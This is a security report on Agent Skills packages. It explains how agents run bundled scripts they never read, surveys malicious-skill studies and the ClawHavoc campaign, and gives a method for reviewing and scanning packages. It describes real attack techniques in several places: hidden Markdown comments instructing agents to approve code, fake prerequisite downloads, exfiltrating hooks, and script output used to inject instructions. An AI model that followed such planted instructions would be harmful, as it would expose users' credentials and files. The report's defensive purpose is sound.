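# Scripts an AI Agent Runs Without Reading: How to Review, Restrict and Audit Them

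## What the model sees when an agent runs a bundled script

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can write a command for a computer but cannot run it by itself. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, most often a command line, and a controlling program that runs each command the model writes and returns the result as text. For example, an agent asked to merge ten spreadsheets might list the files in the folder, run a merge, get an error message and try again.

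Everything the model works from has to fit into its context window, the text it can take into account at a given moment. The window holds the product's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the commands the model has issued and their output. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they pay by the token. The model knows about a file on the agent's disk only through text that has entered the window, which for many files is just the name.

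A skill is a folder that adds an ability to an agent. It must contain an instruction file called SKILL.md, written in ordinary language, and may also contain reference documents, templates and programs, which this report calls bundled scripts. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (16 October 2025) and released it as an open standard on 18 December so that other companies could support it. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "heavily under-specified" in *Agent Skills* (2025).

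Other companies took it up quickly. Willison counted seven products on the standard's home page, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex joined them the next day. Agent Skills, the project that maintains the standard, listed 33 products in its *Client Showcase* in April 2026 and 37 by the start of June, including Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In August representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel released Agent Plugins 1.0, a common wrapper for moving skills between products. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, explains that the wrapper leaves permissions, approval and trust to each product. The same skill can therefore be subject to different checks in different products.

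### The three loading stages

An agent may have dozens of skills installed, and their full text would crowd the context window. The agent therefore loads each skill in stages, a scheme the format's designers call progressive disclosure. *Agent Skills*, Anthropic's reference documentation, gives the current description.

At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description into the system prompt, which takes about 100 tokens per skill. Agent Skills' *Specification* caps the description at 1,024 characters. The model compares the user's request with these descriptions to decide whether a skill is relevant, so each description must say what the skill does and when to use it.

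When a request matches a skill, the agent reads SKILL.md from disk and the whole file enters the context window. Anthropic says this stage uses under 5,000 tokens, and the specification recommends the same limit and fewer than 500 lines.

The agent uses the other files in the folder only when the task calls for them. If SKILL.md refers to another document, such as a guide to filling in forms, the agent opens it and the text enters the context window. The agent runs any program that SKILL.md refers to and receives only what the program prints. Anthropic writes that "the script code itself never enters context".

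Twenty installed skills use about 2,000 tokens at startup. Loading all twenty instruction files, at the 5,000-token ceiling for each, would use 100,000 tokens, not counting reference documents or scripts.

The sentence about script code in Anthropic's documentation was the same in November 2026 as in October 2025, but the summary table around it had become more exact. The older table listed the last stage's token use as "effectively unlimited" and described all bundled files as things the agent executes. The newer one lists no token use until the agent uses a file, and it separates reference files, which load when read, from scripts, which contribute only their output. Google's *Agent Skill best practices* for Gemini CLI describes the same three levels, with sizes in words instead of tokens.

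### One run, step by step

For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (January 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, public sites that index skills for anyone to install. They searched the files for suspicious patterns, ran the suspects in isolated containers, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 157 skills as malicious. One of these, math-calculator, was described as an arithmetic tool, but its script, calculate.py, contained a reverse shell. A reverse shell is a connection that the victim's computer opens to an attacker, giving the attacker a command line on that computer.

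The paper doesn't include an agent session for this skill, so the sum, command and result below are illustrations of how the loading rules would apply.

The user installs math-calculator based on its description. When the agent starts, the name and description go into the system prompt. The user asks for 17 times 23. The model matches the request to the description and issues a command to display SKILL.md, whose text enters the window. Following the instructions in it, the model issues a second command, which runs calculate.py with the two numbers. Python, the program that executes such files, runs the whole script without the model reading its code. It calculates the product and also runs the line that opens the connection. The text "391" comes back, and the agent gives the user the correct answer.

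| | In the math-calculator run | Does it enter the context window? |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A skill described as a calculator | Yes, at startup |
| What the model reads | SKILL.md, with its instructions for doing sums | Yes, when the request triggers the skill |
| The command (illustrative) | Run calculate.py on 17 and 23 | Yes, the model wrote it |
| The returned result (illustrative) | 391 | Yes |
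| What the file also did | Opened a connection to a fixed address, giving an attacker control of the machine | No |

The paper is inconsistent about where the hostile line is. The caption to its illustration puts it at line 32 of calculate.py, but a sentence in the introduction puts it in the instruction file. The difference matters here because the model would have read the line in the instruction file. The account above follows the caption, which is more specific and fits the idea of a calculation script with something added.

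Suppose the user then asks the agent whether it did anything besides compute the sum. If the agent answers truthfully from its context window, it will say no. That answer matches the session's record but not what happened on the computer.

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 vulnerabilities in their 157 skills, and 84.2 per cent of them were in SKILL.md, which the model does read. Only 8.5 per cent were in program files, so a calculator that opens a remote connection is not the usual form of malicious skill. Unread scripts still matter, because the most common single technique, with 159 of the 632 instances, was to download a program from elsewhere and run it. Since so few of the vulnerabilities were in program files, many of those downloads must start from a line in the instructions. The model sees that line but not the downloaded program, just as it does not see a bundled one.

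The same researchers counted a behaviour as undocumented if two reviewers independently judged that a reader could not infer it from the skill's public description. They found undocumented behaviour in 115 of the 157 skills (73.2 per cent), most often contact with a network address that the documentation did not mention. One publisher had produced 85 of the 157 from a single template, so the percentage partly reflects that publisher's habits. Even so, a mismatch between description and behaviour like math-calculator's appears to have been common among the malicious skills, although its hiding place was less common.

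### Why the designers left the code out

Designers keep a script's code out of the model's context for good reasons unrelated to concealment, and the first is to save tokens. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* describes the context window as a "public good", which a skill shares with the system prompt, the conversation, the other skills' descriptions and the request itself. A script that stays on disk takes up none of this space. It also saves the tokens the model would use to write equivalent code in every session. Anthropic gives the example of sorting a list, where generating the result token by token is far more expensive than running a sorting program.

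A script is also more consistent, because a fixed program does the same thing when given the same input, while a model that does the job by generating text may do it a little differently each time. Anthropic's example is its own PDF skill, which includes a script that extracts every fillable field from a form. Claude can run it without loading the script or the PDF into its context window, and works from the list of fields the script prints.

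A script behaves consistently as long as its code, its inputs and everything else it depends on stay fixed. Its behaviour can vary with the date, the name of the machine or the contents of a web page, and it can call other people's software that changes later. Conditional triggers, where a skill does something extra only in certain circumstances, made up 18.4 per cent of the undocumented behaviour that Liu and colleagues recorded. A hundred identical runs of an unread script are therefore weaker evidence about the next run than they would be if someone had read the script and found that it depended on nothing outside itself.

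Leaving files out of the context window also removes any practical limit on what a skill can contain. An author can bundle a complete technical manual, a large dataset or a whole library of programs, and the parts a task doesn't touch take up no context. This benefits the user but makes the package harder to review, because the reviewer has to check everything in it.

### A default, which the agent can depart from

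Anthropic's "never" describes an ordinary run, not an enforced restriction. An agent that can display SKILL.md can display calculate.py the same way, which puts the source code in its context window. Reading as far as line 32 would probably take a few hundred tokens.

The guidance for authors and developers assumes this. Anthropic says code can be both a tool and documentation, and advises authors to make clear whether Claude should run a script or read it. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for companies adding the format to their products, lists scripts alongside reference documents as material that loads when the instructions refer to it. That is looser than Anthropic's account of its own agent. The project also recommends letting the model open any file in a skill's folder without asking the user, because confirming each file would interrupt the work. It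 asks only that products not load the files in advance.

In practice, scripts go unread because normal tasks don't require opening them. The Agent Skills project's guide to scripts tells authors that the help text a program prints on request is the main way an agent learns how to use it. With that text, a model can write a correct command and doesn't need the source code to complete the task. Whether an agent should open the file anyway, and how much it would notice if it did, depends on how well models judge code.

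### What the output can establish

When an agent runs a program, it gets back the text the program prints. The program can also read and write files, start other programs, and send and receive data over the network without printing anything about it.

For any program that prints a given text, someone can write another that prints the same text and also does something else. The harmless calculator and the one in the registry are such a pair. No one who sees only their outputs can tell them apart, and a more capable model would do no better, because the outputs are identical. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the agent's position in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a security analysis of the format: "The agent sees a result without seeing what produced it."

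Suppose that before the run a user would give odds of a hundred to one in favor of the calculator being harmless. A harmless calculator and one that also opens a network connection would both return 391, so the result leaves those odds unchanged, as does any number of correct answers after it. Yet a long run of correct answers tends to make people comfortable with a tool.

Correct answers are some evidence that the program calculates properly, since a wrong answer would show a fault and the user can check 391 by hand. The output of many scripts provides less evidence than a calculator's. Anthropic uses the example of a script that checks a form and returns the words "Validation passed". A script could print those words without examining any field, so the output doesn't show even whether the script did its stated job. Tests such as running the script on a form with a known mistake can establish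 a good deal about the stated job, but much less about anything else the program does.

The author of a script also decides what it prints, so its output is the author's own account of what the script did, unlike most evidence an inspector would accept. The same author normally wrote the description, the instructions in SKILL.md and the help text. If the agent doesn't open the script, everything it knows about the script comes from the author, whose honesty and competence are in question.

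The Agent Skills guide explains that the agent reads both a script's printed results and its error messages to decide what to do next. The wording of an error directly shapes the next attempt, which gives authors a reason to write clear messages. A hostile author can also use the output to put chosen text into the model's context window in the middle of a task, and Li and colleagues list script output among the places where hostile instructions can enter. The agent may not receive all of the output. Many products cut it off beyond a set length, typically 10,000 to 30,000 characters, and the guide suggests that scripts write very large results to a file instead.

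### Who may not have read the code, and what can go wrong

Three parties have an interest in what a script does, and it is common for none of them to have read it.

By default, the model has not read the script. The user decides whether to install the skill, usually from its description and perhaps after a look at SKILL.md. Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user thinks they approved and what the package can then do. The user has in mind the actions that the skill declares in its description and a few optional fields. Installing the skill grants every action open to the agent, including file operations, network calls and starting other programs, for all later sessions without asking again. The gap consists of the actions that are granted but not declared. The specification doesn't require the declaration to be complete, or require products to hold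 the skill to it. The math-calculator skill declares only arithmetic, but on an ordinary personal computer where scripts run with the user's own rights, installing it grants close to everything that the user could do.

The third party is the auditor, a person or monitoring program that examines a session afterwards. An auditor normally works from the transcript, which records the messages, the commands issued and the output returned. For an unread script, the transcript contains the command and the output, so an auditor with nothing else knows no more than the model did and will conclude that the agent ran a calculator and got 391. To learn more, the auditor needs a copy of the script as it was when it ran, or a record made by the computer rather than the agent.

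The user, the model and the auditor can each open the file to see what the script contains, but when one of them reads it, that does not inform the others. A user who reads every line does not put the script in the model's context window or in the transcript. If the model reads the script, the displayed text becomes part of the session's record, where the auditor can read it.

Bundled scripts may well go wrong more often through honest error than through malice. A well-meaning author can write a form checker that stops after the first page, or a clean-up script that deletes more than it should. The printed message may be just as reassuring as a correct program's, and the model passes it on. Unlike an attack, an error has not been deliberately hidden, so it may well show up as a crash, an odd figure or a missing file once somebody tries enough different inputs. Whoever writes a malicious script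 controls the printed output and has every reason to keep it normal.

The available counts do not cleanly separate malice from developers' mistakes. An earlier scan, also led by Yi Liu, flagged at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of 42,447 skills, but Liu and colleagues note that it could not tell the two apart or confirm that the suspicious code ever ran. Their later study ran the code and confirmed malice in 0.16 per cent of a larger collection, a figure they treat as a lower bound because some hostile code stays dormant during a short test. The two studies used different samples and standards of proof, so subtracting one percentage from the other would not give the rate of honest error. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a reviewer who opens a suspicious-looking script will more often find carelessness, or a legitimate tool that needs unusual access, than an attack.

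## Reading a package before approving it

A person can read everything in a skill's folder before installing it, when it is still easy to refuse. Often nobody else has done so. ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub, reports that 77.86 per cent of the skills there had no stars and no comments, and that 85.06 per cent of the skills with readable files showed signs of privileged access.

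Someone who installs only a few skills can read them in a reasonable amount of time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, had two security researchers label 200 skills by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes each. At that speed, a team could review a dozen skills in three to six hours. A registry could not keep up, since the 66,157 skills that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected from ClawHub in *From Instructions to Exploits* would take one reviewer roughly eight to sixteen working years. In practice, the job falls to whoever is about to install the skill.

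### Listing the files and marking what can run

The reviewer downloads the package without installing it and lists every file, including those whose names begin with a dot, which many programs hide. The list must come from the folder itself, because SKILL.md may not mention every file. The reviewer also checks for unusually large files. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill whose README, normally a page or two long, contained a malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of padding.

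Reviewers should open text files as raw text. SKILL.md uses Markdown, a formatting language whose comments are hidden when the page is displayed with formatting, and some Unicode characters are invisible even in raw text. Liu and colleagues describe a code-review skill with 312 stars on GitHub whose comments, hidden on the formatted page, told the agent to approve any code marked as exempt from security checks.

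Next the reviewer marks everything that can execute. Scripts are easy to find because their names usually end in .py, .sh or .js. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, rates them a high concern because they run with full access to the agent's environment. Commands written into SKILL.md can do as much as a script, whether they appear as numbered steps, setup instructions or samples for the agent to copy.

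Some commands run while the skill is loading. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets an author put a command in SKILL.md after an exclamation mark. Claude Code runs the command and replaces that line with its output before the model receives the text. Anthropic calls this "preprocessing, not something Claude executes". The model writes the command that starts an ordinary unread script, but here it receives neither the command nor any sign that one ran. The disableSkillShellExecution setting lets administrators turn this feature off for skills that users install.

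The header of SKILL.md needs the same attention. It can define hooks, which are commands that the product runs at set moments, such as before or after every tool the agent uses. Liu and colleagues studied 157 confirmed malicious skills, including Hooks Automation, whose hooks watched every action the agent took, sent the results to outside servers and copied out the agent's memory when the session ended. Another header field, allowed-tools, lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user. All other tools stay available, despite the field's name. A separate file, .mcp.json, can connect the agent to an outside tool server. A malicious skill called Lark Agent included this file with login details already filled in, which connected anyone who installed the skill to the attacker's workspace.

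Declared dependencies are packages by other people that the scripts need. They count as executable because the scripts load and run their code. A reviewer should at least check that each is the well-known package it appears to be, not one with a similar name. Compiled programs, password-protected archives and long blocks of encoded text go on the list as unreadable. The reviewer can ask for the source code, but without it that part of the package remains unreviewed.

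### Comparing the code with the description

Before reading any code, the reviewer lists the inputs, outputs and outside services given in the skill's description. A reviewer who has already seen an upload in the code will find it easier to read one into a vague description. Reassurances don't belong on the list, because malicious skills include them too. One publisher was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills, and in all 85 it told users that their credentials were never transmitted, next to a command that downloaded and ran a program from a remote server.

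Then the reviewer checks the code against the promises and records each file path it reads or writes, each network address it contacts and each secret it uses, such as a password or an API key (a password that programs use to identify themselves). *SkillConsist* (2026), which describes an automated method for the same comparison, suggests a useful format for the notes, with four entries for each behaviour: the condition that triggers it, the object it affects, its effect, and its location in the files.

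Anthropic recommends searching the package for terms that indicate network access, such as "http", "curl" and "fetch", and for paths that lead outside the skill's folder. This is a good start, but a search misses addresses that the code assembles while running, so someone still has to read the code. Koi (2026), a security company that audited ClawHub, found two working skills for searching a prediction market. Around line 180, inside the search function, one line fetched and ran a remote program that gave the attacker control of the machine. Koi thinks the attacker put it there because reviewers tend to focus on installation steps and obvious starting points.

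Many mismatches are harmless. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) gives the example of a skill whose documentation and code disagree about how results are sorted. That is worth reporting to the skill's author, but it doesn't mean the code accesses anything new. A mismatch is more suspicious when the code uses a file, address or secret that the description gives no reason to expect.

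### Approve, reject or ask

The reviewer can approve a package when every entry traces back to the description and the users accept what the description covers. A form-filling skill that openly sends each form to a web service meets the first condition, but a hospital might still refuse it.

A reviewer is justified in rejecting a package immediately if it sends a secret off the machine without explanation, contains an instruction to hide something from the user, includes deliberately disguised code, or requires a program the reviewer cannot read.

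If an unexplained entry has a plausible innocent cause, the reviewer should ask the skill's author about it and leave the skill uninstalled in the meantime. Two of the eight false alarms that Liu and colleagues found in their survey of skills were harmless web requests for usage statistics or updates. The author's reply is itself unverified, so the reviewer should ask for a corrected package that either documents or removes the address, and read that package.

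A second reader is useful for borderline cases, because experienced people will disagree about them. The two researchers who labelled the 200 skills disagreed on 34 of them (17 per cent), mostly where the code could have been either a legitimate function or an attack, and settled these with a third colleague. Anthropic also tells organisations that authors should not review their own skills and that every update needs a full new review.

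### A form-filling skill with two scripts

An invented skill, laid out like the PDF example in Anthropic's documentation, contains SKILL.md, a guide called FORMS.md and two scripts, fill_form.py and validate.py. According to its description, it fills in PDF forms and checks them for missing fields. The reviewer writes down three expected actions: it reads a form and the user's answers, writes a completed copy, and lists any empty fields. The description does not mention the internet.

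| Where | When it happens | What it touches | Effect | Covered by the description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md, step 1 | User asks for a form to be filled in | fill_form.py | Runs it on the form and the answers | Yes |
| fill_form.py, line 3 | Step 1 | A public PDF library, no version given | Loads other people's code | Yes, but ask for a fixed version |
| fill_form.py, lines 10–42 | Step 1 | The form and the answers | Reads both | Yes |
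| fill_form.py, line 57 | Step 1 | A new PDF in the same folder | Writes the completed form | Yes |
| SKILL.md, step 2 ("always validate") | After every form | validate.py | Runs it on the completed form | Yes |
| validate.py, lines 8–30 | Step 2 | The completed form | Lists empty fields | Yes |
| validate.py, line 36 | Step 2 | A fixed address on an outside server | Uploads the completed form | No |
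| Both scripts | Any time | Passwords and keys | None used | Nothing to explain |

FORMS.md has no row because it contains no commands, which the reviewer knows only from reading it.

The upload on line 36 should stop approval. Finding empty fields doesn't need a network connection, and a completed form probably contains a name and address and perhaps bank details. When the script ran, the agent would receive "Validation passed" and report that the form was ready. The author may run an online checking service and have forgotten to mention it, but sending whole documents to a stranger without notice is serious enough to reject this version. The author can submit a documented one.

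Zhao and colleagues found this arrangement in pptx_skill, a real skill for editing PowerPoint files. After the step that saves the presentation, SKILL.md had a mandatory step that ran a backup script, which sent the file to a fixed third-party server. The backup would seem routine to someone who read only the instructions, and the script alone would show only an upload, which many legitimate skills perform. To see the problem, a reviewer has to read both and know that the user asked for a local edit.

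Liu and colleagues describe what looks like a copy of the same skill among their 157. It was 98.3 per cent identical to a legitimate PowerPoint skill, with three lines added to a file of 484. The address in Zhao's specimen contains the name SkillJect, which is also the name of a research tool. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), that tool plants hidden steps in skills automatically. The specimen may therefore have come from a security experiment, though anyone who used it would still have sent their files to a stranger. When a package resembles a well-known one, it helps to compare the two with a tool that shows differences line by line, because three added lines are easy to miss in a read-through.

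### How much of the trouble is in scripts

*Agent Skills in the Wild* describes the earlier scan in which Liu and colleagues could not separate malice from mistakes. They collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, near-empty files and skills not in English. Their tools flagged 26.1 per cent of those. A flagged "weakness" may be a deliberate attack, careless code or a pattern that could be dangerous in some circumstances. About half of the flagged skills (12.8 per cent of those kept) had only minor problems, such as dependencies without a fixed version. The researchers put 5.2 per cent of the 31,132 in their most severe class and called these likely malicious. That label seems too strong, because when they read the 87 highest-risk skills themselves, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23.

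The tools flagged 40.6 per cent of skills with scripts and 24.2 per cent of skills with instructions only, so skills with scripts were about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. Liu and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that skills with scripts are 2.12 times "more likely" to have a weakness. Their figure is an odds ratio. The odds of being flagged were 40.6 to 59.4 (about 0.68) for skills with scripts and 24.2 to 75.8 (about 0.32) for the others, and 0.68 divided by 0.32 is roughly 2.1. Part of the gap may also come from the method, since a pattern-matching tool has more to match in a skill with more code.

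The same figures look quite different to a reviewer deciding where to spend time. Only 3,574 of the skills had scripts, so the flagged skills with scripts number about 1,450 and those without about 6,670. Some four-fifths of the flagged skills contained no script at all. (The paper also gives 3,574 as the number of scripts, so the split may not be exact.)

The 157 confirmed malicious skills show the same pattern, with 84.2 per cent of their 632 problems in SKILL.md, 8.5 per cent in code files, and the rest in configuration files and elsewhere. Excluding the prolific publisher, whose 85 templated skills account for 370 of the problems, could weaken this pattern but not reverse it. Even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, 162 of the other publishers' 262 problems, or 62 per cent, would be there too, and at most about a fifth would be in code files.

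Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk report in *Technical Report* that all 76 of the skills they confirmed as malicious contained malicious code patterns, and 91 per cent contained manipulative instructions. The apparent conflict with Liu's results is probably because the two teams counted different things. Snyk's researchers classified content by type, and the techniques they describe include disguised commands inside installation instructions. Such a command is malicious code under their scheme and a problem in SKILL.md under Liu's. If so, most malicious skills do involve code, but the reviewer finds it, or only a link to it, in the instructions.

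The figure for scripts may be too low, since a script that stayed inactive during Liu and colleagues' short test run would not have been counted. *MalSkillBench* notes that researchers have mostly studied attacks through instructions and have paid less attention to bundled scripts. Still, a reviewer who opened the scripts and skimmed SKILL.md would have missed most of the cases known so far.

Nearly three-quarters of the malicious skills had undocumented behaviour, which gives some support for comparing the code with the description. Network addresses made up 47.2 per cent of the instances and disguised code only 11.0 per cent, so a reviewer will more often be looking for a plain address missing from the description than for disguised code. Liu and colleagues also report that undocumented behaviour rises from none of the basic attacks to all of the advanced ones, but both endpoints are true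 by definition because they used undocumented behaviour to define the levels.

The study doesn't report what share of harmless skills have undocumented behaviour, and the value of the test depends on it. Suppose the share is one in ten. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills among their 66,157, a little under 1 per cent. At that rate, only about one in fifteen skills with undocumented behaviour would be malicious, and the rest would just be poorly documented. This is a good reason to let reviewers choose "ask" as well as "reject".

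### ClawHavoc and the fake prerequisites

The largest known campaign of malicious skills relied on instructions that led to code outside the package. OpenClaw became popular very quickly in early 2026, and anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious upload to 27 January and the mass release to 31 January, when seven accounts published 386 malicious skills. Koi disclosed and named the campaign on 1 February.

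The skills were disguised as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and finance tools. Their documentation looked professional and ran to 500 to 700 lines by Antiy's measurement. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", it listed a helper program as required. The instructions for Windows users were to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and run the program inside. Mac users were told to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the command line. That command installed Atomic Stealer, malware that collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

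VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined one of the skills, called Yahoo Finance, which contained hardly any code and which no antivirus engine flagged. VirusTotal concluded that the workflow itself was the malware. A reviewer who only opened scripts would have had nothing to open, but one who marked every command in SKILL.md would have written a row for the helper program, which runs before first use, comes from an unrelated account, cannot be read, and has no connection with looking up share prices. That is enough to reject the skill without finding out what the program does. To approve a skill with an outside download, a reviewer has to obtain and read the download too, and even then the author can replace it afterwards.

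Published counts of the malicious skills differ widely, mainly because the researchers counted different things on different days.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub; 335 belonged to ClawHavoc |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | 314 | Skills from one publisher, hightower6eu |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository, from 12 accounts |
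| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February | 76 | Skills confirmed by hand among 3,984, counting each once whatever its number of versions |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Malicious skills after ClawHub had grown past 10,700 |

The "over 300" in later accounts, including Unit 42's, is Koi's 335 rounded down. Antiy's figure is the highest because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed, and it also includes a few skills that Koi treated as separate from the campaign. Antiy attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu, about twice VirusTotal's count from three days earlier. Deleted uploads and repeated versions may explain much of the difference, but Antiy doesn't say whether it counted versions separately. Snyk's 76 is a minimum because its researchers did not have time to review everything their tools flagged. The best figure for the size of the campaign when Koi disclosed it is 335.

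In 338 of Koi's 341 packages, the hostile step was an instruction to download or paste something. The other three had it in their scripts: the two prediction-market skills with the line buried in the search function, and a weather tool that sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address. A reviewer would have had to read both SKILL.md and the scripts to catch all 341, since reading only the scripts would have caught just three.

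The method was still in use after the first clean-up. On 17 May, one account published two skills for users of the TradingView charting service. Unit 42 found that they had the same kind of prerequisite section and the same detour through a text-sharing site, but with a new server behind it. Unit 42 recommends reading the source files line by line and checking every outside connection against the documentation.

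## Scanning packages with automated tools

According to OpenClaw, ClawHub processes thousands of newly published versions a day, far more than people could read. Registries and many companies therefore run a static scanner first. A static scanner checks a package's files without running them, so it uses the same evidence as a human reviewer.

### How scanners reach a verdict

The invented form-filling skill, with its undocumented upload on line 36 of validate.py, shows how the methods differ.

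The simplest scanners search the files for text that matches a list of rules. A rule might describe an upload command, or a phrase telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The search is quick, gives the same result every time, and shows the reviewer the exact line that matched. An upload rule would match line 36, but it would also match the upload in a legitimate backup skill, because it doesn't take the skill's description into account. Rules also work poorly on prose, because an instruction to an agent can take almost any wording, while a program usually has to name the function it calls.

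Antivirus engines similarly compare files with records of known malware. Google's VirusTotal runs each file through about seventy such engines and checks web addresses against lists of harmful ones. It would probably find nothing in validate.py unless somebody had already reported the file or the server.

Other scanners parse a script into its grammatical structure, which lets them distinguish a real function call from the same word in a comment. Data-flow analysis, also known as taint tracking, then follows values from a source, such as a password file, and reports any that reach a sink, such as a network connection. In validate.py it could trace the completed form from the lines that read it to the upload on line 36, which is much more informative than finding the upload alone. The analysis needs a separate parser for each programming language, and Cisco's *Skill Scanner* offers it for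 Python files only. It also normally covers only what happens inside the program. If the agent follows an instruction in SKILL.md to copy a private file into a folder and a script later uploads the folder, analyzing the script won't reveal that the folder contains private data.

A language model can read the prose and code together and compare the skill's description with what the skill does. This is also the human reviewer's main test. The model could flag line 36 because the description never mentions the internet. But its verdict can change between runs, so Cisco offers a setting that repeats the analysis and keeps the findings that appear in most runs. Text inside the package can also influence the verdict because the package is part of the model's input. NVIDIA's documentation for its *SkillSpector* scanner mentions protective wording in the model's instructions for this reason.

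Most current tools combine methods and add the findings into a score. In an early version of SkillSpector, a low-severity finding adds 5 points, a medium one 10, a high one 25 and a critical one 50. The tool multiplies the total by 1.3 if the package contains executable scripts, and it advises "do not install" for any score above 50. The form-filling skill might get 25 points for file contents reaching the network, 10 for the upload itself and 5 for a PDF library with no fixed version, which makes 40, or 52 after the multiplication. If the author fixed the library's version, the score would fall to 45.5 and the advice would change to "caution", although the upload would be unchanged. A skill that openly offered to send forms to a web service would get the same points under these rules, unless the optional language-model stage removed them.

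### How far rules go without a language model

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures what a scanner can catch without a language model. In five stages, the tool counts suspicious keywords, looks for the unusual byte patterns of encoded content, traces data flow, checks for odd combinations of software libraries, and compares the capabilities a skill declares with its code. It combines the results into a weighted score from 0 to 100, giving data flow the largest weight, and treats a score of 25 or more as a detection.

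The test set contained 2,000 real skills and 266 malicious ones, most of them made by inserting attacks into real skills. The tool detected 62 per cent of the malicious skills, but the rate varied widely with the type of attack. It caught 26 of the 28 skills that stole data and none of the 11 that damaged the user's own files. Deleting someone's project folder takes the same ordinary function as clearing out temporary files, and the only difference is which folder is deleted and whether the user wanted it gone. The tool caught 5 of the 12 skills that attacked through written instructions, and those five contained blocks of code that triggered its keyword rules. The groups are small, so the individual rates are rough, but missing all 11 of the skills that damaged files is unlikely to be due to chance.

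Chen and colleagues also scored 138,133 public skills and flagged 1.75 per cent. They inspected the highest scorers by hand and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as kits for testing a company's defences, which naturally contain dangerous-looking commands. The scoring tool can read bundled scripts, but this scan covered only SKILL.md because downloading the scripts would have exceeded GitHub's limits. The results therefore provide no evidence about bundled scripts.

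### What the current tools cover

Cisco's scanner has eight analysers, but a basic scan runs only three: pattern rules on all files, an integrity check on compiled Python, and a trace of chained shell commands. The user has to turn on the data-flow analyser, the language model, VirusTotal and Cisco's cloud service, so two people who ran the scanner may have done very different checks. According to Cisco's table, even the language-model analyser covers only SKILL.md and the scripts, so a command in a reference document such as FORMS.md may be checked by little more than the pattern rules.

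SkillSpector now covers 68 patterns in 17 categories, according to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*. It runs the rule-based checks by default, looks up dependencies in a public database of known vulnerabilities, and can use a language model to compare a skill's claims with its code. NVIDIA says the tool can't read text in images or analyse compiled or encrypted code, and may miss patterns in languages other than English.

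ClawHub has changed its checks several times. In February 2026, after the first wave of malicious uploads, OpenClaw began sending every skill to VirusTotal, which runs antivirus engines and a feature called Code Insight that uses Google's Gemini model to read the whole package. ClawHub approved skills that Code Insight judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned everything daily. By mid-2026 ClawHub had its own reviewer, ClawScan, a language-model agent that weighed the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's pattern rules before giving a verdict. The current audit page, described in OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, no longer lists VirusTotal. It combines SkillSpector, ClawScan's own analysis and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent.

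A skill's ClawHub page can show an audit result of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. Review means the user should read the findings, though the skill may well be legitimate. Pass means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. OpenClaw leaves low-confidence findings off the public summary, so a skill can have findings even if its page shows none.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three scanners that ClawScan was using in May, across 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7 per cent of them, VirusTotal 7.7 per cent and the pattern rules 6.6 per cent. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three. Going by the published counts, at least one scanner flagged about 35,600 skills, and 82 per cent of those were flagged by only one. A registry that rejected every flagged skill would therefore lose about 53 per cent of its skills.

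ClawScan's final verdict was malicious for 206 skills. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector 14, a far lower rate than SkillSpector's rate for ordinary skills. Koc and colleagues explain that VirusTotal looks for malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions and permissions that give an agent too much power. This probably explains most of the difference. However, ClawScan had access to all three scan results before it decided, so its verdicts are not an independent test of the scanners. The researchers also counted a missing or failed scan as no flag, which may account for some of the 192 malicious skills that SkillSpector did not flag.

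### MalSkillBench

Measuring a scanner's accuracy requires skills already known to be malicious or harmless. *MalSkillBench* (June 2026) provides 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public registries and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. The researchers made the other 3,214 by using a language model to build attacks into copies of legitimate skills. They ran each generated skill with a real agent in an isolated container and kept only those that showed the intended behaviour, about 86 per cent. Attacks through instructions often leave no trace on the system, so for these a second language model judged the agent's replies. Two researchers then checked a sample of 300 by hand and agreed with every label. The harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed its screening.

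The researchers tested nine skill scanners and VirusTotal. Two of the scanners ran both with and without a language model, which makes twelve configurations.

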